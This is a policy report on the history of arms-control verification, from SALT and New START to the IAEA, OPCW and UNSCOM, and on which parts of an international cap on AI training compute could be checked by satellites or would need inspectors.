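The two governments raised doubts about compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission, which had no authority over either of them. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and any staff it chose to Geneva at least twice a year, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that this privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The commission could not impose sanctions,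 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes.

The two governments resolved some compliance problems without inspectors. In 1973 American analysts noticed unfamiliar new silos in Soviet missile fields. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control, and the Americans accepted this after several years of talks and further intelligence. In 1976 the Soviets fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted it and agreed not to begin sea trials of more missile submarines until they had caught up. According to an official American account reprinted in Russian Life (2008), every Soviet activity that Washington questioned under SALT I either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation. But the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the launch-control silos among alleged Soviet infractions.

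### Warheads that satellites could not see

A photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, but it was fitting existing ones with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target (Russian Life, 2007). The Interim Agreement allowed this. By the mid-1970s the Americans had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, so the same number of launchers now held 1,650 warheads.

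SALT II, signed in 1979, used counting rules because neither side could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried in their silos. Radars could, however, track the objects that a missile released in a flight test. So if a party had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. At two fields in Ukraine, the Soviets kept single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles in silos that the Americans could not tell apart. The Soviets agreed to count all 180 launchers there as holding multiple-warhead missiles.

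Rules like this deliberately overcount, because they count equipment by what it could do. This gives each party a reason to keep its permitted and restricted equipment visibly different. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its main limits. President Reagan abandoned that policy in 1986, partly because of unresolved complaints about Soviet compliance.

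### A radar in the wrong place

The most serious of those complaints concerned a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside a country might guide interceptors as well as warn of an attack. In the summer of 1983 American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, facing north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

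The radar violation had been easy to detect because the rule concerned position and direction, both visible in photographs. Resolving the dispute took six years. The Standing Consultative Commission discussed the radar without result, and nobody had the authority to rule on it. The Reagan administration called it a probable violation in 1984 and a definite one in 1985. Moscow complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain and offered to trade concessions. In September 1987 it let three US congressmen walk around the site, and soon afterwards it halted construction.

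The United States then said it would sign no new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviets dismantled the radar. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such a treaty and was willing to disown his predecessors' decisions. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later he told the Soviet parliament that it had openly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. An inspectorate could hardly have found the radar sooner. A respected one might have more quickly discredited the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but the Soviets gave in because they wanted a new treaty, which required American agreement.

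### Inspectors from the other side

The 1987 INF Treaty abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites were no longer enough to verify compliance, because these missiles were small and rode on vehicles that could move at night. Coe and Vaynman write that the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept the same from the Soviets, because Soviet officials could have studied stealth technology and industrial processes in American factories.

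The two sides limited the inspections to what both would accept. Each could make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each also kept monitors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans scanned large containers leaving the plant. The scans could identify the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

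Later treaties extended this system to the long-range weapons that SALT had counted from orbit.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked the other |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers, frozen at about existing levels | National technical means only |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range, cut to zero | Up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, and monitors at one factory gate |
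| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads by counting rules | A dozen types of inspection, notifications, and exchanged recordings of flight tests |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,550 warheads | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year, and notifications |

New START inspections required each side to reveal little. Inspectors announced their arrival at least 32 hours ahead and named the base they wanted to see only after landing. Their hosts told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the shapes. If one missile in five had carried an undeclared warhead, a single inspection would have had a 20 percent chance of finding one, and ten inspections would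 have had an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10). Between inspections, each side notified the other when it moved or converted a weapon, so satellites could catch inconsistencies. The parties carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

When an arms agreement has only two parties, they normally inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones. They did so in 53 percent of the multilateral ones, and treaty organisations or outside bodies handled the rest. Institutions also ran 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects another. The paper came out of a short online research sprint, and its counts cover what negotiators wrote down, not how well it worked.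 Still, they suggest that governments turn to an institution when an inspection implies an accusation.

### The end of New START

A party to a reciprocal verification system can shut it down. The two sides paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, including its part in the transparency process (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*), but said it would still respect the limits. Its last declaration had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling. After the suspension, the Americans could still count launchers by satellite and saw no large breach, but they could no longer certify the number of warheads.

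New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August, when that period ended, the two governments weren't discussing a replacement. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

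On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they laid out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. So for now, nothing legally restrains the two largest nuclear forces.

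Governments have usually ended these agreements openly. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed reconnaissance flights, in 2020, as HCSS (2024) recounts. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied this, and by then the treaty's inspections had been over for more than a decade. As with Krasnoyarsk, intelligence agencies had found a suspected violation and nobody could rule on it, but this time the United States had nothing to offer that Russia wanted enough to concede.

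### A ban without verification

In the same year as SALT I, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It had no inspections. A state could take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviets expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it ran under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and American scientists argued for years over whether to believe it. Intelligence agencies learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged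 the programme in 1992.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses this history to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign anything. It notes that compliant states never saw the Soviet defection coming. That is a strong argument against an unverified ban but a weaker one against a verified ban, since the Soviet government mostly kept to the SALT limits that the Americans could check in the same decade.

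Inspecting a germ laboratory would have been harder than counting silos. The same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a biological weapons programme needs little space and can destroy its stocks quickly. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets and probably wouldn't catch a country determined to cheat.

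### When verification exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman think that this kind of objection explains why arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might arm and another watches for it. If the first state tries to arm, it pays a cost k and succeeds within a period with probability λ. A success reveals itself. A failed attempt comes to light with probability τ, which rises as the state opens itself to monitoring. The condition for deterring a secret attempt is

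δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where δ is the discount factor, S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and G is what the violator gains by arming instead of being caught and punished. On the left is the reward that the violator can expect to lose, and on the right is what it can expect to gain. Take invented values of 0.95 for δ, 2 for S, 5 for G and 0.1 for k. If λ is 0.1, monitors need an 11 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If λ is 0.2, they need 31 percent. The faster a state can arm, the more closely others have to watch it.

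Close monitoring can also endanger the state under inspection. Visits that rule out a secret weapon may reveal where to attack, how weak the defences are, or how to organise a coup. If the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal, the other state will refuse access. The two can reach an agreement only if some level of access would expose cheating without endangering the inspected state.

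Coe and Vaynman apply this to several cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s even though he had little left to hide. The inspectors needed to see sites where he lived and his bodyguards worked, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The gate at Votkinsk is the encouraging case, since both sides found a measurement that could verify compliance while revealing little else.

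Surprisingly, they find that if monitoring did not harm security, a deal would always be possible, even when cheating could bring a decisive new weapon, because the victim would find out at once and could respond as well as it would have without a deal. They report similar results when both states can arm. The assumption about the victim's response may not hold for AI, because a government that had disbanded its AI research teams under an agreement might respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

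They also suggest getting around the trade-off by having a third party inspect everything and report only whether the state is complying. This would work if both sides believed that the monitor was impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't infiltrated it.

### What carries over to the United States and China

The Soviet–American record suggests that states can verify limits themselves when there are two parties, the objects are large and easy to count, both sides have comparable means of observation, and each can retaliate credibly. A limit on AI between the United States and China would meet some of these conditions better than others.

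The largest AI training runs involve roughly two parties, the United States and China. But New START failed to get a successor partly because China's nuclear arsenal had grown large enough for Washington to insist on including it, and cheaper training will bring more countries into AI. Washington and Beijing also have less practice negotiating arms control than Washington and Moscow had. They last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate the most advanced models, and that the American process is voluntary and incomplete. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would limit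 the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices.

Large data centres are about as conspicuous as missile silos, but the chips inside are not. Ten thousand chips of the 2022 generation, mounted in servers, weigh about 160 tonnes and would fit on about eight lorries. The chips also have many legitimate uses, whereas a silo has only one use. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that the counting and capping used in arms control doesn't suit AI because AI is a general-purpose capability. A SALT-style rule could treat every big data centre as if it were training a forbidden model, but that would penalise most of the industry.

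Both countries have good satellites, but training a model produces nothing like a flight test for outsiders to track. The trade-off between transparency and security is severe, because to learn what the chips are computing, verifiers need access to the machines that hold the model's weights and code, which each side most wants to keep from the other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider devices that would analyse chip activity confidentially, as an equivalent of the Votkinsk scanner. They expect that violators could get around such devices until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but their reliability is unclear, and China's closed political system would probably make them less useful there. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*,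 a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also find that the available methods vary in maturity.

Retaliation is the condition least likely to hold for AI. A Soviet violation of SALT could not have disarmed the United States, which had hundreds of missiles hidden at sea and could add warheads to others. So the United States could safely spend six years arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar. A forbidden AI training run might take only weeks, and a commission that met twice a year might not discuss it until the model was already in use.

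## What have international inspectorates done that states could not do alone?

In June 1946 the United States proposed the most centralised system of arms control that any government has put forward. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to place nuclear energy under an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mines and enrichment plants, which concentrate uranium-235 until the metal can fuel a weapon. Countries could run only safer facilities, such as small research reactors, and would need a licence to do so.

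The idea that an international authority should own all enrichment plants came from a committee that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The committee considered leaving the plants under national control and sending inspectors, but concluded that inspection alone would fail. An enrichment plant for power stations looks much like one for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. If the authority alone could own such plants, finding a national one would be enough to establish a violation.

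Baruch added that violators should be certain to face punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country first renounce nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, with governments mostly policing themselves. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviets, who tested their own bomb in 1949.

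Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's timetable, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet mines and industry while only the Americans had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check the Soviet Union. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and perhaps no plan for international control would have stopped it. An AI authority that took over the largest data centres would face a similar dispute, because the leading country would give up more and the others would have to trust that country until the authority took control.

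### Auditing uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller role. Countries own their plants and the agency audits them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all its nuclear material.

The process starts with a declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the inventory that each facility has to submit, which itemises the type, quantity, location and physical form of its material. Inspectors then check whether the figures add up:

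material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg should have 600 kg left. If inspectors measure 597 kg, the missing 3 kg could be in a weapons laboratory or stuck in the pipes, or it could be a measurement error. Errors matter most at big plants. At one that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. So the agency also puts seals on containers to show whether anybody has opened them, and installs cameras to record what happens between visits. Inspectors call the result "continuity of knowledge". If it breaks, they have to measure everything again.

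The IAEA designs these checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, this is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. The agency also sets timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors should check. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month.

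The IAEA bases these intervals on how long a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb parts. It pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the rest of the weapon, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. An AI inspectorate could similarly base the timing of its visits on breakout time. Monthly visits would catch the five-week run on a hundred thousand chips described earlier, if the inspectors knew which building to visit.

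Chips would be easier to audit than plutonium in one respect, since inspectors can count individual chips exactly. Krawec suggests a confidential inventory of each data centre's chips, servers and networking equipment, but rates this as hard to achieve soon because a central body would need the power to demand these inventories. An inventory also wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

The IAEA's great achievement is the number of states and sites it covers. The agency reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Few governments would let American, Russian or Chinese officials make routine visits to their reactors, and few could afford to send their own officials everywhere. An international staff gives Brazil and Japan the same information about each other as it gives the United States.

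### Undeclared programmes

An audit can show that declared material is still where it should be, but it provides little evidence about material that a government never declared. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and accounted for its declared reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enrichment in other buildings at the site.

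After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. One inspector called these "dream conditions for verification" in interviews published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. The inspectors found an enrichment effort that had been expected to produce large amounts of weapons-usable uranium by the mid-1990s, according to a participant's history published by exportcontrols.info. An IAEA account of the search acknowledges that national intelligence services held what little was known beforehand about secret sites, and gave inspectors edited versions of it. But those services had missed most of the nuclear programme. Coalition planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

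The IAEA concluded that it had to look for undeclared activity as well as check declarations. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had it in force. The IAEA was confident for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

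The new techniques had already worked in North Korea. In 1992 the government there declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and measured how much americium they contained. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one plutonium isotope decays into it, so the proportion shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations over about three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

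American satellite photographs then showed two sites where the North Koreans seemed to have hidden the waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced a month later that it would leave the treaty. Satellites could not have dated the plutonium, and the inspectors probably couldn't have found the waste sites by themselves. Even with both kinds of evidence, nobody could make North Korea open the sites, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

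### Losing access in Iran

Iran shows how quickly an inspectorate's knowledge can go out of date. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Its access since then has been partial at best.

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
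| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared sites, and other places under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared sites, but no longer the workshops that made centrifuges for enrichment |
| June to late August 2025 | Nothing |
| Late August 2025 to February 2026 | The Bushehr power station and some other undamaged sites |
| Since the renewed attacks of 28 February 2026 | Bushehr only |

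The inspectors temporarily regained some access after September 2025, when the IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. That autumn they carried out seven checks at four undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran ended the September agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the agency's board adopted a new resolution on the country's nuclear programme. After the attacks of February 2026, inspectors returned only to Bushehr, which they visited in June and September.

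IAEA inspectors have not been back to any of the bombed sites. Iran's most dangerous material was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the enriched uranium. Nobody outside Iran has publicly accounted for it since, although the IAEA aimed to check it every month. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted with concern that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material at several Iranian facilities.

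Even less is known about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without inspectors on the ground, the IAEA has relied on commercial satellite pictures, which any government or newspaper could have bought. In early 2026 these showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The IAEA asked to visit, and Iran refused.

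Iran's foreign ministry accused the IAEA of one-sided reports and complained that it had not identified the attacks as the main cause of the disruption, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran also said it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening more attacks. Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's information had to stay confidential.

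Iran has an interest in discrediting the inspectors, but its fear of being attacked is reasonable. The United States and its allies argue that Iran is stalling. At the IAEA's November board meeting, they said there was no technical reason inspectors couldn't return (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Even if an inspectorate promises not to leak what it learns, it can't promise that its most powerful members won't bomb the sites it visits.

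### Chemical factories and Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has a more intrusive mandate than the IAEA. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which bans the weapons for everybody, including the great powers. Its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy stockpiles of tens of thousands of tonnes. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

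The OPCW also inspects private industry, which makes it a closer model for AI. Factories that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities have to declare them, and inspectors compare the records with the equipment on site. Companies can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets, as long as they find another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year among nearly 5,000 eligible sites. With random selection, a factory could expect a visit about once in twenty years, so the OPCW concentrates on the riskier chemicals.

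A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that seriously suspects another of breaking it can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. On paper, this is about as strong a power as any inspectorate has, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused had cleaned up in the few days before they gained access.

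Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. They recommend that unusual computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would help if the anomalies were clear, but false alarms at commercial data centres could be frequent and expensive.

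Syria's civil war led the OPCW to start identifying who had carried out chemical attacks, a job its founders had not planned in detail. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But the attacks continued, and the OPCW sent a team to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. From 2015 a joint investigation with the UN could name the perpetrators, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW itself that power.

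Samples kept from earlier work were important in these investigations. When sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, chemists found that impurities in samples from the attack matched those in sarin ingredients the OPCW had taken from Syria's declared stockpile years before. French intelligence reached the same conclusion from its own samples, so a capable state could do this too. But most governments have no such laboratory, and the Syrian government could more easily dismiss a French accusation than one based on material it had handed over, although Russia rejected the OPCW's findings anyway.

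The OPCW did much worse at finding weapons Syria had not declared. It had warned for years that the declaration had gaps. After the government fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that more than a hundred sites might be connected to the chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

### A network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 specific countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. But the CTBTO, the organisation set up to prepare for the treaty, has built most of its planned monitoring network of 337 facilities. Its instruments around the world detect vibrations in the ground, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for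 radioactive particles and gases.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the network was little more than half finished, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon, which distinguished the explosion from an earthquake or a large conventional blast.

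The United States could have detected this test with its own instruments, but the CTBTO gives its data to every signatory that wants it, including countries that would otherwise have to take the Americans' or the Russians' word. The system also shows that governments may pay for shared monitoring before they accept a binding limit, so a register of large data centres could start before a binding limit on AI. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, and the network may miss very small explosions. A remote network for AI would depend even more on inspectors to follow up, because it would have no signal as distinctive as an explosion to detect.

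### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Iraq provides the strongest evidence for neutral inspectors and some of the strongest evidence against trusting them. In 1991 the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. UNSCOM did some of its best work by comparing Iraq's imports with its needs. Its biologists learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria, although the country's hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced germ agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month.

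Iraqi officials often moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM turned to national intelligence services, which helped it intercept Iraqi security communications. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. Iraq had made similar accusations for years. By then UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq for good, and the United States and Britain had bombed the country for four days in December 1998, hitting security organisations that inspectors had investigated.

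The scandal exposed a weakness in the proposal for a neutral third party that inspects everything and reveals only whether a state is complying. Inspectors need tips from intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, and the agencies have a reason to want something in return. Most of UNSCOM's inspectors were on loan from governments. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), employed its own staff, and UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

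UNMOVIC began inspections in Iraq in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war over weapons it said Iraq still had. In less than four months it carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, including some that intelligence agencies had suggested. Blix later said those tips had led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA concluded that aluminium tubes the American government had described as enrichment centrifuge parts were probably for rockets. It also found within days that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

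After the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American-led search found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had been much more accurate than the intelligence agencies. Blix had still reported that Iraq had not accounted for quantities of anthrax and nerve agent, and in January 2003 he criticised its cooperation. He never said that Iraq had no banned weapons. The inspectors were right largely because they reported what they had found and did not treat missing paperwork as proof of weapons.

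The findings didn't change minds in Washington or London, but most members of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue, and the two governments abandoned their attempt to get the Council's authorisation for the war. A neutral finding was worth most to governments that had no intelligence of their own and had not yet decided what to do. Many countries would be in that position in a dispute over an AI limit, but the United States and China might not be.

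Inspectors can also help a government prove that it has disarmed. South Africa built seven nuclear devices in the 1980s and had secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to a former inspector's account published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023). After the government disclosed this in 1993, the IAEA checked the old production records and the remaining uranium. South Africa could have invited the Americans instead, but its neighbours might have been less willing to accept their word.

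### When states choose an inspectorate

Chennery and colleagues examined arms agreements using a database at Uppsala University and found that the best predictor of who inspects was whether an agreement had two parties or more than two. When the members of a multilateral agreement did not inspect each other, they created a new body slightly more often than they used an existing one. Institutions had access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other tended to examine particular items more closely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in the same data that institutions were eight to nine times as likely as states to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals.

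Several of the bilateral arrangements, however, come from a series of treaties between the same two countries, and the need for an inspectorate may depend less on how many countries join an agreement than on how many opposing sides they form. The 22 countries in the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe belonged to two opposing alliances, and they carried out thousands of inspections without an international inspectorate. An AI agreement between an American-led group and a Chinese-led one could work the same way. The case for a common inspectorate would be stronger if countries outside both groups acquired enough chips to matter.

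The two Uppsala papers disagree on what to do about AI. Chennery and colleagues would have governments oversee laboratories directly at first and prepare for an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would build a new inspectorate for a multilateral treaty, because they think its findings would be harder to dismiss as political. They also expect trouble hiring for it. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years and already loses expertise as a result. One reason for a permanent body is that it can retain technical knowledge, but that would be hard if its best people left for the companies they had been inspecting.

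The most powerful countries would also have to let an AI inspectorate in. The IAEA built its nearly universal system by treating the five nuclear powers differently. They choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and the agency has no authority over their weapons. A compute cap would have to bind two of those five, the United States and China. The OPCW is a better precedent, since it inspected American and Russian stockpiles, but by then both countries had decided to give up weapons of limited military use. Even so, the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibited inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

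## Which parts of a compute cap can be checked from outside a country, and which need inspectors inside?

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a government wants to finish one secretly in 100 days. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of full speed completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the government needs about 29,000 chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, they draw about 29 megawatts. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, about 290 chips drawing 0.3 megawatts would be enough to break it.

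Published proposals set the compute cap anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). They would therefore detect a site that could break the highest cap in 100 days, but a site just large enough to break the lowest cap in that time would look like any other air-conditioned building.

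| Chips | Power | Largest run in 100 days | What a satellite shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling towers that look odd on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Ordinary air conditioning |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing, estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Its *FAQ* therefore implies that 29,000 of the 700-watt chips Nvidia introduced in 2022 would need about 40 megawatts. But most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and the same chip performs twice as many operations per second in that less precise format. The violator would then need half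 as many chips, so a treaty would have to specify which operations counted. Neither correction brings the 10^24 run close to 10 megawatts.

### Declared chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that verifiers must monitor every place with enough computing power to break the agreement. This gives verifiers three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by job and found that the proposals concentrated on monitored chips. They then asked whether each job would remain feasible as the cap fell.

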